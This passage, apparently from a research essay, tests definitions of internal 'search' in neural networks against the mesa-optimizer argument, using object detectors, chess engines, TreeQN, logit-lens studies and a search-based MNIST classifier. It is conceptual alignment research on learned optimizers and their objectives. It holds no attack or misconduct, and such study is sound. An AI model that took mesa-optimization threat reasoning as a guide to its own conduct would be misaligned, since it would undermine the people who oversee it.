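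At any single step, a pointer network does the same job as the tiny AlgZoo networks that find the second-largest number in a sequence, except that it could do so for a list of any length. This flexibility is useful, but it gives us no new reason to think the network has an objective. Vinyals and colleagues call the candidates "target classes", and they made the number of classes depend on the length of the input.

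Requiring input-dependent candidates also excludes clear cases of search. Suppose someone chooses between the same two routes to work every day. Each morning she hears the traffic report, imagines both drives and picks the faster one. Her candidates were fixed years ago, and only her evaluation of them depends on the traffic report. If already knowing the routes means that she isn't searching, then the word no longer applies to one of the simplest forms of planning.

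### Candidates that the network composes

The strictest version requires the network to build its candidates from parts or work out their details, instead of receiving them ready-made. This is close to the ordinary meaning of "generate". This version excludes classifiers whose programmers chose the labels, CLIP when its user supplies the labels, and a single step of a pointer network, whose candidates come from the input.

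Object detectors are a harder test. A detector has to find the things in a photograph, draw a box around each and label them. Faster R-CNN, which Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, introduced, does this in two stages:

1. A small network slides over the features of the image. At each position it starts from nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes, called anchors. A typical image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has about 20,000 anchors. For each one, the network computes a score for how likely it is to contain an object and four numbers that shift and resize the box.
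2. Where two of the adjusted boxes overlap heavily, the program discards the one with the lower score, which leaves about 2,000. It passes up to 300 of the highest-scoring boxes to a second network, which labels them.

The adjusted boxes depend on the image, and no programmer listed them in advance. The system produces them, scores them and discards most of them, which matches the wording of the generate-and-evaluate definition very closely.

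Ren and colleagues tested how much each step contributes by fixing the weights of a separate detector and changing only the boxes it received. With 300 proposed boxes, the detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, was 56.8%. It fell to 52.1% when they switched off the adjustments, so that the detector received plain anchors. When they removed the scores and passed on 100 boxes at random, it was 44.6%, compared with 55.1% for the 100 highest-scoring boxes. So the network benefits both from working out its candidates and from selecting among them. With 1,000 boxes the scores hardly mattered (55.8% without them and 56.3% with them), presumably because a random sample that large usually contained enough good boxes.

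The first stage arguably doesn't evaluate what it generates. The score and the four adjustments come from two parallel layers that take the same features as input, so the network scores a box without using the result of its own adjustment. The second stage does evaluate the boxes after they have been proposed, because it classifies the contents of each box using the features from inside it.

It is hard to see why anyone who denies that an image classifier searches would say that Faster R-CNN does, except in the ordinary sense that it searches a photograph for objects. The detector does the classifier's job and adds locations. It doesn't plan, and the boxes it proposes are guesses about where things already are. If composing boxes is enough to count as search, the definition still includes systems that give no special reason to expect a dangerous objective.

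A defender could require a more substantial kind of composition, in which each candidate combines several parts. This would exclude Faster R-CNN, because each of its boxes begins as an anchor that the designers laid out on a grid, and the network only moves and stretches it. A chess program would pass, because it combines several moves into a line of play, and every additional move multiplies the number of lines. The requirement would also explain why exponential growth looked promising, since such growth comes from combining parts.

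### Fixed moves and new sequences

Chess shows why the candidates should be combinations and not their parts. Every chess move takes a piece from one of 64 squares to another, so a list of 64 × 63 = 4,032 pairs of squares covers almost every move (when a pawn reaches the far side, the player must also choose a new piece). The rules of chess fix this list in advance. If single moves were the candidates, and fixed candidates ruled out search, no chess program would count as searching.

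A designer could use the list of 4,032 moves as the classes of a classifier. The network would take in a position, compute a logit for each move and return the highest-scoring legal move. A traditional program uses the same moves, but it examines sequences of them, such as its own move, the opponent's reply and its next move. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 27,000 such three-move sequences. The program's designers listed none of them, so the program has to build each one it examines.

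The same is true of the algorithms that *Searching for Search* gives as examples most people would accept. Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use, builds lines of play out of legal moves. A*, a method for finding short routes, builds paths out of individual steps. Both can build new sequences from an entirely fixed set of steps.

Requiring the candidates to be sequences would not rule out every ordinary classifier. Suppose an engineer stores a thousand ten-move plans and trains a network to produce one logit for each. The network takes a position as input and returns the number of the highest-scoring plan. It constructs none of the plans itself, and internally it is an ordinary classifier with a thousand classes. *Searching for Search* similarly contrasts a program that stores a book of chess openings with a much shorter one that might find the same moves by searching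 through their consequences.

Composing a sequence is not enough to count as search either. A pointer network that plans a tour of 50 cities selects one city at a time. There are 49! possible orders from a given starting city, about 6 × 10^62, and the network computes at most 2,500 scores, 50 at each of 50 steps. If it simply takes the highest score at each step, it composes one tour and never compares it with another. It may be following a good rule, like always going to the nearest unvisited city. A search would have to compose at least two tours, or the beginnings of two, and select between them by score.

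Beam search does this by keeping several of the most promising unfinished sequences, extending each in different ways, scoring the results and again keeping only the best. Vinyals and colleagues used it because finding the most probable sequence exactly is "computationally impractical" when there are so many possible sequences. Programmers wrote this procedure, so its presence doesn't make the trained network a mesa-optimizer. But a network that had learned to do the same thing internally would fully satisfy the condition.

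Of the conditions in this section, requiring a network to compose several candidates and select among them excludes the most classifiers, and it doesn't exclude chess programs or A*. It still admits Faster R-CNN unless we also require each candidate to combine several parts. Even then, it admits a network that assembles several sentences and keeps the one that sounds most natural. That network qualifies because it compares combinations that nobody gave it, but it need not predict anything about what would happen if someone read the sentence.

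The condition also excludes some systems that ought to count. A chess program that looks only one move ahead takes each legal move, works out the resulting position, scores it and picks the best. It doesn't combine moves, and its candidates come straight from the rules. The condition excludes the driver with two familiar routes and the robot with two doors for similar reasons. These systems look like search because they work out where each option would lead before scoring it. That depends on how they evaluate candidates, not on how many candidates there are or where they came from.

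## Requiring a learned evaluation, or one that predicts consequences

Another way to reject premise 2 is to accept that a classifier assigns a number to each class but deny that the number is an evaluation. Anyone who argues this has to say what an evaluation involves.

### Learned and hand-written evaluators

The weakest proposal is that the system must have learned how to score its candidates. This requirement still admits classifiers, because training sets the weights for every class, and it excludes many programs that clearly search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes traditional chess engines as combining a tree search with a handcrafted evaluation function. A very simple function of this kind counts 1 for each pawn, 3 for each knight or bishop, 5 for each rook and 9 for the queen, then subtracts the opponent's total. A programmer chose these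 values, so the engine didn't learn them.

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, has used both hand-written and learned evaluations. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024), version 16 scores positions with a fast neural network, which its developers trained on the estimates of an earlier version that relied on human chess heuristics. If search required a learned evaluation, the versions before the neural network would not have been searching, even though they already compared huge numbers of positions.

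As with a hand-written argmax, a hand-written evaluator may affect whether a network counts as a mesa-optimizer, but not whether it searches.

### Shared evaluators

A shared evaluator is a single routine, E(x, c), that scores any candidate c for an input x. The piece-counting function is a simple case, because it can score any chess position. An ordinary classifier has separate weights for each class. This difference seems relevant to safety, because a system that can score an unfamiliar candidate appears to apply a general criterion, while separate weights might only be a list of associations.

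As stated, though, the condition is too easy to meet. A programmer could wrap a classifier in a routine that takes an image and a class number k and returns the logit for class k. One routine then scores every candidate, although the network computes exactly what it did before. The condition therefore has to require E to give a sensible score to a candidate that never appeared in training. A wrapped classifier with three classes fails this test because it can only return an error when asked to score a fourth.

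But a logit is mostly a dot product, wₖ · h, and a routine for dot products accepts any list of weights of the right length. In the three-class example, the image had the features (2, 1) and "dog" won with a logit of 2.5. Someone could add a fourth row of weights, (1, 1), and the same routine would give it a score of 3, which beats "dog". That score is meaningless if someone made up the row, but it may be a reasonable measure of how much the image resembles a horse if the row is the average of the features of a few horse photographs. CLIP's text encoder can compute a useful row from the word "horse" alone.

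All three cases use the same calculation, so a dot product can't distinguish systems that have a shared evaluator from those that don't. The difference is whether the system can produce a suitable vector from the candidate itself. An ordinary classifier can't, because it has only the rows it learned in training.

This version excludes ordinary classifiers, but it admits CLIP, pointer networks and the second stage of Faster R-CNN, which can score any box in a photograph. None of them seemed to be searching in the sense that matters. This version also excludes some systems that should count. Suppose the robot with two doors has a separate simulator for the room behind each door. It couldn't score a third door without a third simulator, but that is no reason to deny that it searches between the two.

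### Stored and computed values

The robot seems to search because it works out where each door leads before it scores the doors. Taufeeque and colleagues require this kind of prediction in their definition of search. Hubinger and colleagues don't, but their example is a network that "predicts the outcomes of potential plans" and looks for one with a desired outcome.

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, has precise terms for the contrast. The value of a state, v(s), is the total reward that an agent can expect from that state onwards. The value of an action, q(s, a), is the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s. When each action leads to one definite next state s′, the two are related by

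q(s, a) = r + γ v(s′)

where r is the immediate reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

An agent that has only state values must work out the next state, s′, for every action before it can compare the actions. Researchers in the field regard this one-step lookahead as the simplest form of planning. An agent that has action values can skip it, because each action value already contains the result of looking one step ahead. The agent picks the action with the highest value, as a classifier does with its logits, and doesn't need to know what any action leads to. DQN, the standard network for learning action values, also has the same kind of output layer as a classifier. *TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) describes DQN's final layer as producing one output per action.

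Suppose an agent can press a left lever, which produces cheese, or a right lever, which produces water. The agent is hungry, so cheese is worth 10 to it and water is worth 4. One version of the agent stores a value for each lever. The other stores what each lever produces and, separately, what each product is worth. Both versions press the left lever. Then the agent eats its fill, and cheese is now worth nothing to it.

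| Agent | Left lever | Right lever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values, hungry | 10 | 4 | Left |
| Computed values, hungry | Cheese, so 10 | Water, so 4 | Left |
| Stored values, full | 10 | 4 | Left |
| Computed values, full | Cheese, so 0 | Water, so 4 | Right |

The agent that computes values switches at once. The other agent switches only after low rewards have reduced its stored value for the left lever. If each press moves that value halfway towards the reward received, it falls from 10 to 5 after one press and to 2.5 after two, so the agent switches on the third press.

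Psychologists have run this kind of experiment on rats. In *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, Daw describes how rats that have practised pressing a lever a great deal may keep pressing it for food they don't currently want, while rats in other conditions take into account that they don't want it. Psychologists call the first behaviour habitual and the second goal-directed. Daw connects goal-directed behaviour with algorithms that compute values from a model of the task, and treats this as a form of search. In contrast, he writes that in a leading theory of reward learning in the brain, animals learn action sequences "without any search at all".

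An action value is itself a prediction about an outcome. The stored 10 for the left lever, for example, predicts how much reward will follow. If predicting reward were enough to meet the condition, DQN would meet it with an ordinary output layer. The condition must therefore require the system to predict a state or event, such as the arrival of cheese, and compute the score from that prediction.

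Adapting at once doesn't prove that an agent computes values either. If training included both hungry and full animals and hunger was an input, the network could store four values instead of two, one for each combination of lever and appetite, and switch levers immediately. A change of goal distinguishes the two agents only if training didn't cover that change.

Some agents with one-step lookahead also fail to adapt to a new goal. The lever agent adapted because it kept the value of cheese separate from everything else, and because the reward came immediately after the press. A chess program that looks one move ahead has to use stored values to score positions from which the game may continue for another 40 moves. If the players switched to a variant in which the first to lose all their pieces wins, the program could still work out the next position correctly, but its scores for those positions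 would be wrong.

### A chess network "without search"

Ruoss and colleagues provide an unusually clear comparison of these ways of scoring. They trained transformers to play chess and first presented the result as grandmaster-level chess "without search". They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the player's chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves. They then trained three predictors, each of which leads to a different way of choosing a move:

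- **Behavioural cloning.** The network receives a position and computes a logit for each of 1,968 possible moves. Training teaches it to predict Stockfish's preferred move, and the agent plays the move with the highest probability.
- **Action values.** The network receives a position and one move, and estimates the chance of winning after that move. The agent runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate.
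- **State values.** The network receives only a position. The program applies the rules of chess to find every position that a legal move could lead to, runs the network on each and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.

Behavioural cloning is the move classifier from the previous section, with a shorter list of moves. The two value predictors are also classifiers, but their classes are 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100%. They compute a probability for each interval, and the agent averages the intervals, weighted by these probabilities, to get one estimate for each move. The classifier is therefore the evaluator, and the agent takes the argmax over moves afterwards.

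The state-value agent clearly performs one-step lookahead. The action-value agent is harder to classify. It scores every legal move separately, but the program never works out the position that a move would produce. The network receives each move as one of 1,968 code numbers, so it could not sensibly score a move whose number never appeared in training. It can score familiar moves in unfamiliar positions, so it is a shared evaluator if the candidate is a position together with a move, but not if the candidate is the move alone.

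The strongest agent used action values and had 270 million parameters. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, against humans in fast games on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. (These are Elo ratings, on which a player with a 200-point lead is expected to score about 76%.) It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. AlphaZero, which combines neural networks with tree search, solved 95.6% when it ran 400 simulations per move.

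Ruoss and colleagues say that their agents use no "explicit search". Monroe and Chalmers group the same models with agents that work by "emulating a search of depth 1", because the models evaluate every legal move and choose the best. But they also describe the models as reaching grandmaster strength "without search". When AlphaZero uses only its value network, Ruoss and colleagues don't mark it as searching, while Monroe and Chalmers include it in the depth-1 group.

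"Depth 1" fits the state-value agent better than the action-value agent, because only the state-value agent predicts what follows a move. But the difference is small in chess, where the position and the move together determine the next position. If a programmer put the rules of chess and the state-value network in one box, the box would take a position and a move and return a score, as the action-value network does. The action-value network could also be working out the next position internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found signs of look-ahead inside another chess network, Leela Chess Zero. So we can't tell from a network's inputs and outputs whether a value is stored or computed.

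Performance doesn't settle the matter either. Ruoss and colleagues compared the three predictors using a smaller, 9-million-parameter model. The action-value agent solved 83.3% of puzzles, the state-value agent 77.5% and the behavioural-cloning agent 65.7%. The action-value agent did better than the state-value agent even though only the state-value agent uses explicit lookahead. But the action-value predictor had far more training data, since one position gives a score for each of its roughly 30 legal moves. A further test with equal amounts of data largely confirmed that this explained its advantage.

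A better comparison uses one program in different ways. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero can score moves directly or score positions, and so can Monroe and Chalmers' network, the Chessformer. The Elo ratings are as follows:

| Program | Move scores only | Position scores only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Chessformer | 2347 | 2385 | Not tested |

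Choosing moves by position scores adds between 38 and 215 points, and tree search adds another 440 to 480 to the two programs that have it. Some of the first gain may come from position scores being easier to learn than move scores, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead. It does suggest that one-step lookahead, if it counts as search, is much weaker than the search that makes the top engines so strong.

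A small repair to the action-value agent makes it even harder to classify. In chess, players can draw if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position, so it can't detect repetitions. For games against humans and other programs, Ruoss and colleagues therefore added code that checks whether the agent's next move would trigger the rule and, if so, sets the move's estimated chance of winning to 50%. This is one-step lookahead for a single rule, and like the lever agent's lookahead, it takes effect without retraining. It can't prevent the opponent from forcing a repetition several moves later.

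The other repair is for positions that are almost certainly won. Several moves may fall into the highest of the 128 intervals, so the agent's estimates don't distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five. The agent can keep switching between winning plans without completing one. When its top five moves all have estimates above 99% and Stockfish's evaluations confirm this, the program plays whichever of them Stockfish, an ordinary search engine, ranks highest.

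### TreeQN

In TreeQN, the agent that Hubinger and colleagues call an optimizer by design, the lookahead takes place inside the network. Farquhar and colleagues designed TreeQN as a replacement for the final layers of DQN, so it also receives a state and returns one value per action, but it computes each value in several steps:

1. An encoder turns the current state into a vector z.
2. For each action a, a transition function turns z into another vector, zₐ, which is meant to represent the next state. The network also predicts the immediate reward.
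3. A value function, V(z) = w · z + b, scores each predicted state. It uses the same w and b for all of them.
4. The value of an action is its predicted reward plus γ times the value of the state it leads to.

The network can repeat the second step to look further ahead. With four actions and a depth of two, it predicts 4 states and then 16 more, and passes the values back up the tree. At this stage it averages the branches, using softmax to favor the better ones, instead of keeping only the best, because averaging lets training adjust the network's weights along every branch.

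TreeQN and a classifier both compute scores as dot products, but TreeQN applies the same weights w to each predicted state's features, while a classifier applies each class's own weights to the same features h. TreeQN can therefore score a state or a sequence of actions it has never encountered. Its transition function has separate weights for each action, however, so an additional joystick button would require new weights and more training.

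The difference between the two arrangements can disappear. Suppose the current state is z = (2, 1), the value weights are w = (1, 2), and we ignore rewards and constants. Going left swaps the two features, and going right leaves them unchanged. The predicted state after going left is (1, 2), which scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The predicted state after going right is (2, 1), which scores 4, so the agent goes left.

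Now suppose an engineer applies the swap to the value weights in advance. The row for "left" becomes (2, 1) and the row for "right" stays (1, 2). Multiplying these rows by the current state gives 5 and 4, the same scores as before, and the old and new scores match for every other possible state too. The network is now an ordinary output layer with two rows of weights and makes no predictions.

The real TreeQN applies a curved function (tanh) in its transitions, so an engineer can't generally simplify it in this way. But the example shows that predicting states and storing one row of weights per action can give identical results for every input. The results differ only when something inside the network changes. If w changes to (2, 1), the version with lookahead gives 4 for left and 5 for right, so it switches to right immediately. The simplified version keeps going left until someone recalculates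 both of its rows.

It is also uncertain whether TreeQN's predicted states are predictions at all. The network is trained to estimate action values accurately, and the basic method doesn't require zₐ to resemble the encoding of the state that actually follows action a. Farquhar and colleagues found that adding a penalty for the difference didn't improve performance, though a similar penalty for wrong reward predictions did. They acknowledge that the transition model is only "weakly grounded" in the environment and that one could also view TreeQN as a network without a model, whose layers have a tree-like structure.

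Whether a network meets the consequence condition therefore depends on what its internal vectors represent, which a diagram of the architecture can't show. The same uncertainty would apply to networks with no built-in tree. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently expressive DQN might learn an algorithm similar to TreeQN's. Its last layer would still produce one number per action, so the network would look like a plain classifier over actions to someone who examined only that layer.

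### Puzzles with no predicted outcome

The consequence condition has a more basic problem, which is that some clear cases of search don't predict what would happen in any world. Suppose a host has to decide which of Ann, Bob and Cal to invite, subject to four rules:

- The list must include Ann or Bob.
- If it includes Ann, it must include Cal.
- It can't include both Bob and Cal.
- It must include Ann or Cal.

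A program could go through the eight possible guest lists and check each one against the rules. The empty list and Cal alone both break the first rule. Bob alone breaks the fourth, Bob and Cal together break the third, and Ann alone breaks the second. The sixth list, Ann and Cal, satisfies all four rules, so the program returns it.

This program generates candidates, evaluates them and selects one based on the results. Programs that solve much larger puzzles of the same kind are standard examples of search. But this program only checks whether a combination of names satisfies some rules. It doesn't predict what will happen if Ann and Cal come to the party, so a condition that requires predicted outcomes would exclude it.

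One could broaden "consequences" to include whatever follows logically from a candidate. For example, choosing Ann alone has the consequence that the list breaks the second rule. The program then qualifies, but the classifier may again qualify too, because given an image's features, it follows from choosing "dog" that the match between features and weights is 2.5. Excluding the classifier would require a further distinction between working out a fact about a candidate and simply scoring it, which the broader definition of "consequences" doesn't make.

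The other option is to say that predicting outcomes is a condition for planning, and that puzzle solvers search without planning. Safety researchers worry mainly about systems that act in the world, so they might be content with a definition of planning. However, the line between planning and puzzle solving isn't firm. Engineers can translate a planning problem into a puzzle whose variables stand for statements such as "the robot is at the door after one step", with rules that describe how the robot moves. A solution to the puzzle is a plan. The program that finds it could run the same algorithm on a guest-list puzzle, so whether the program predicts outcomes depends on what the variables stand for.

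### An explicit objective separate from the candidates

The guest-list program's four rules do form an explicit objective. They are separate from the candidates, and the host can change them without changing how the program generates lists. If Ann falls out with Cal and the host adds a rule that they can't both come, the program will report that no list works. The lever agent likewise stores the value of cheese separately from the fact that the left lever produces it. Later proposals about retargetable general search build on this kind of separation.

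An ordinary classifier has no single criterion that someone could replace to change how it ranks all the classes. In its last layer, only the dog weights make the second output stand for dogs, and the same weights determine how well "dog" scores. Changing them changes only that class's score. The lack of a replaceable criterion may be the best reason so far to deny that the classifier's logits are evaluations under an objective. It also clarifies the 2019 definition's requirement that the objective function be "explicitly represented".

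"Explicit" can't also mean easy to read, though. The value networks in AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero are separate from the moves they help choose, and a program can apply them to any position, but nobody can tell what they reward by looking at their weights. If an objective had to be readable, these programs would count as searching only if they had hand-written evaluators, or perhaps only when they reached checkmate and the rules determined the score.

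The condition also admits systems that look things up. Suppose a user gives CLIP a folder of photographs and asks for the one that best matches "a dog on a beach". The photographs are the candidates and the description is the criterion. CLIP can score photographs that were not in its training data, and its choice changes immediately if the user changes the description. But it only finds the best match in the folder, using the same calculation it uses to classify an image.

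Requiring both predicted outcomes and a separate objective excludes this use of CLIP, but also excludes the guest-list program. It still includes something very close to a classifier. Suppose that, given a photograph of a mushroom, a network outputs a probability of 0.9 that the mushroom is edible and 0.1 that it is poisonous. A programmer adds a table of penalties: 100 for eating a poisonous mushroom, 1 for throwing away an edible one, and 0 otherwise. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10 for eating the mushroom and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for throwing it away, so the program throws it away.

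This program predicts the possible results of each action, scores them with an explicit objective and selects the better action. If the programmer changes the objective, the program's choice can change immediately. It does what the lever agent does, but with probabilities instead of certain outcomes. Yet the only learned part is a plain image classifier, and the rest is a four-entry table and a little arithmetic.

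Someone who accepts the lever agent as a minimal case of search should probably accept the mushroom program too. Hubinger and colleagues are cautious about how much would follow from this. In a footnote, they say they assume that search gives a system enough structure for us to expect a coherent objective, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. The mushroom program has a coherent objective, but only because a programmer wrote it in. The program also evaluates both options in one pass and stops, without using either score to decide what to consider next.

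## Requiring iteration

The remaining repair rejects premise 4 by requiring iteration. *Searching for Search* supplies good grounds for this. According to the post, processes that look as different as Monte Carlo tree search and natural selection tend to generate candidates, evaluate them and use the results for "iterative refinement of the solution space". A plain classifier has no such refinement step. It computes its logits once, argmax returns a label, and the logits have no further effect.

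Rubi Hudson's *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) defines search as an iterative process that generates an initial set of options, uses that set to generate new sets, and continues until it chooses a single action. Hudson compares three methods. "Babble and prune" generates options at random and concentrates the next round on the best ones. Stochastic gradient descent keeps a single option and modifies it at every step. Binary search starts with all the options and discards half of them each round. These methods differ in how many options they hold and what they do to them, so iteration is one of the few things they share.

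A task from *Three questions about mesa-optimizers*, another forum post, shows the advantage of iterating. A network receives a polynomial P(x) and must output the x between 0 and 1 at which P(x) is highest. The post suggests that the network might try many values and output the best, or might learn Newton's method, which uses the slope at one point to work out where to look next. For P(x) = x − x³, the answer is about 0.5774. Trying 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gives 0.6. Newton's method, starting at 1, moves to 0.667, then 0.583, then 0.5774, which is correct to four decimal places.

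"Iteration" could mean any of three things here:

- Repeated computation: the system works in several steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before.
- A repeated routine: the system applies the same operation, with the same weights, again and again.
- Score-guided iteration: the scores of the candidates examined so far determine which candidates the system examines next.

Newton's method repeats computation, uses the same routine each time, and lets a score affect which value comes next, if we count the slope as a kind of score. A loop that tries eleven values in order also repeats a routine, but no score affects which value comes next. An ordinary deep classifier does only the first of these things, since each layer has its own weights.

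### Refinement from layer to layer

Repeated computation excludes only networks with a single layer, so it can't answer the triviality objection. Some classifiers even seem to improve an answer step by step. In a residual network, each block of layers adds a correction to the features instead of replacing them:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ)

*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) shows that each of these corrections, when small, changes the loss (the error that training reduces) by roughly Fᵢ(hᵢ) · ∂L/∂hᵢ, where the second factor is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training therefore encourages each block to move the features in a direction that lowers the loss, much as gradient descent would. In image classifiers with ten classes, the researchers found this pattern in every block and most strongly in the later ones. Accuracy rose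 gradually when they attached the final classifier after successive blocks near the end of the network.

In the three-class example, the image had features (2, 1) and "dog" had a softmax value of 0.61. Suppose another block adds (−0.5, 0.5). The features become (1.5, 1.5), and the logits for cat, dog and bird become 1.5, 3 and 0. The softmax value for "dog" rises to 0.79, which lowers the loss if the image shows a dog.

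But the blocks don't compute the loss, which depends on the correct label and so isn't available after training. They also don't use the logits, which exist between blocks only when a researcher attaches the last layer early. The blocks make corrections that helped during training, and these corrections aren't based on any candidate's score. Hudson's definition doesn't clearly exclude this case, because one of the steps it allows is "thinking", which means keeping the same options while changing how the system considers the input, and a deep classifier keeps the same ten labels while changing its representation of the image at every layer.

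Researchers can read language models in a similar way. The logit lens applies a model's output layer to the features at an earlier layer to rank tokens at that depth. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung et al., 2025) used a version with extra trained weights for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. By the last layer, about 80% of these early top tokens no longer ranked first.

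Gupta and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions come closer to generating and evaluating. In roughly the first half of the layers, the valid answers (A, B, C and D) rose to the top of the ranking, and the later layers reordered them. To check this without the lens, they copied features from a model that was labelling a sentence "positive" or "negative" into the same model as it answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the features came from early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they came from later ones.

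So the model seems to assemble a short list and then choose from it. That would support premise 2 for this task, because the list forms while the network runs. But it isn't score-guided iteration, because the options appear together, and Gupta and colleagues don't show that a low score for one leads the model to generate another.

A chess network is a better candidate for that. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela Chess Zero and played the moves preferred at each of its 15 layers in a tournament. The Elo rating was 351 before the first layer, 993 after the sixth, 1117 after the twelfth and 2268 after the last. The middle layers' ranking of moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking, and the probabilities were about equally spread out at every depth. The layers therefore reordered the moves rather than gradually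 concentrating probability on one. In one puzzle, the top choice changed from queen moves to captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and finally the winning knight sacrifice.

This looks like a player who tries one idea after another. However, Sandmann and colleagues also found thousands of "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Nearly half of these had a winning line that ended in checkmate. A search program normally keeps the best candidate it has found, so it would not drop a forced checkmate. When the researchers applied the network's own position scores to the positions after each move, the winning move scored higher than the chosen one in 97% of the forgotten puzzles, so the network's choice of move did not follow its own scores.

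Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change to a learned preference for safe moves, and adjusting the features to counter that preference recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They also found that the network represents later moves of the winning line, so it does more than switch between learned preferences. But a sequence of top-ranked moves is poor evidence that the score of one led to the next. *PatchLens* (2026) also warns that the lens shows what information a layer contains, which may differ from what the model uses.

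### Classifiers that run in a loop

Requiring a repeated routine excludes ordinary feedforward classifiers, but some classifiers do repeat one. *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* describes a system of many small cells that together form an image of a handwritten digit. The cells exchange messages with their neighbours until their labels for the digit match. They all apply the same rule at every step, but the task is still to assign one of ten labels to an image.

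Such a system could even use its current scores to compute later ones. Suppose each cell sends its scores for the ten digits to its neighbours, and each neighbour adjusts its own scores in response. A cell that scores 7 highest may then switch to 1 because the cells around it score 1 highest. The candidates are still the same ten digits throughout. To exclude this classifier, the condition has to require that scores change which candidates the system examines.

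*Medical Image Registration* describes a network that aligns medical scans by warping one image to match another, then taking the warped image as input and warping it again. The post presents this design as a way to encourage mesa-optimization. Each attempt influences the next, but the network could improve the match without scoring its attempts, just as someone can straighten a picture by pushing up whichever corner looks low.

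Language models cause a more serious problem, because their logits do affect later steps. A model that always writes its highest-scoring token adds that token to the text and then runs again on the longer text. If "The" outscores "A" at one step, the model next scores words that might follow "The" and never scores the words that might follow "A". The scores of earlier candidates therefore determine which candidates come next. On a literal reading, this argmax classifier performs score-guided iteration every time it writes a sentence, although it never compares one sentence with another.

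A defender can reply that the later tokens belong to a new choice, which the model makes after settling on "The", so they are not alternatives to that token. The condition should therefore require that scores guide which further candidates the system examines for the same choice. Newton's method meets this condition because all its values of x are candidate answers to one question, but the language model meets it only if it returns to an earlier choice and examines more candidates for it.

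### A digit classifier that searches

At least one image classifier passes even this amended condition. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, wanted a classifier that small, deliberate changes to an image couldn't fool. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their method, analysis by synthesis, trains a separate generative model for each digit. Each model learns to turn a short list of numbers, z, into an image of its digit. To classify a new image, the program does the following:

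1. For each of the ten digits, it tries 8,000 random settings of z and keeps the one that scores best.
2. From there it takes 50 steps of gradient descent, adjusting z to improve the score.
3. It compares the ten final scores, using a modified softmax, and returns the digit with the highest.

The score for digit y rewards a close match between the generated image G(z) and the input x, and penalises unusual settings of z. Leaving out a constant, it is

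−‖G(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − (penalty for z)

where σ sets how much a mismatch counts. For every image the program scores 80,000 random settings and takes 500 gradient steps.

Schott and colleagues then attacked this classifier and several others in many ways. In the table, "overall change" limits the combined size of all the changes to an image, "change per pixel" limits how much any one pixel can change, and "12 pixels" limits how many pixels can change. The adversarially trained network was trained on attacked images, and the binary version of analysis by synthesis first turns every pixel black or white.

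| Classifier | Unaltered images | Overall change | Change per pixel | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary version | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The method was a clear advance against two kinds of attack, but it didn't scale well. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it classified only 54% of them correctly.

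In a forum discussion of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization, one commenter described this system as a mesa-optimizing image classifier and predicted that most future systems would be mesa-optimizers. Another disagreed, arguing that a mesa-optimizer would run once on each input, while this system runs ten separate optimizations. This commenter added that each optimization adjusts an image of one digit to match the input, whereas the base objective is to give the correct label.

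The number of optimizations doesn't seem important. A route planner that finds the best motorway route and the best back-road route before choosing between them is still one planner. The mismatch in objectives is a better reason to deny that the system is a mesa-optimizer. A simpler reason is that programmers wrote the sampling and the gradient steps, so the search is there by design, as with TreeQN. But the system still searches, because the score of each z determines which z it tries next, and the second commenter accepted that it contains optimizers.

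A defender of iteration can welcome this result. Hubinger and colleagues said only that classifiers don't optimize "in general", and under this condition the classifier is an exception for a good reason. It searches among generated images for a digit that resembles the input, then chooses among the ten labels with the usual argmax. Requiring iteration picks out a real difference in how this classifier works, but that difference doesn't make its objective any more worrying.

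The first step of the procedure also gives a reason to doubt that search requires iteration. If Schott and colleagues had skipped gradient descent, the program would still have composed 80,000 images, compared each with the input and used the best matches to choose a digit. Its matches would have been worse, but the process would still seem to count as search.

### Sixty-four plans at once

The same doubt arises for a planner. Suppose a network controls a robot that can move up, down, left or right, and the network plans three moves ahead. It contains 64 copies of a simulator, one for each of the 4³ = 64 possible plans, and they all run at the same time. One shared evaluator scores the square where each plan ends as minus its distance from the goal, measured in squares. The network returns the plan with the highest score.

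Suppose the goal is two squares to the right and one up, and there is a wall immediately to the robot's right. A move into the wall leaves the robot where it is. The plan "right, right, up" wastes two moves and scores −2, and "right, up, right" wastes one and scores −1. Only "up, right, right" reaches the goal and scores 0, so the network returns it. The score of one plan never affects whether the network evaluates another.

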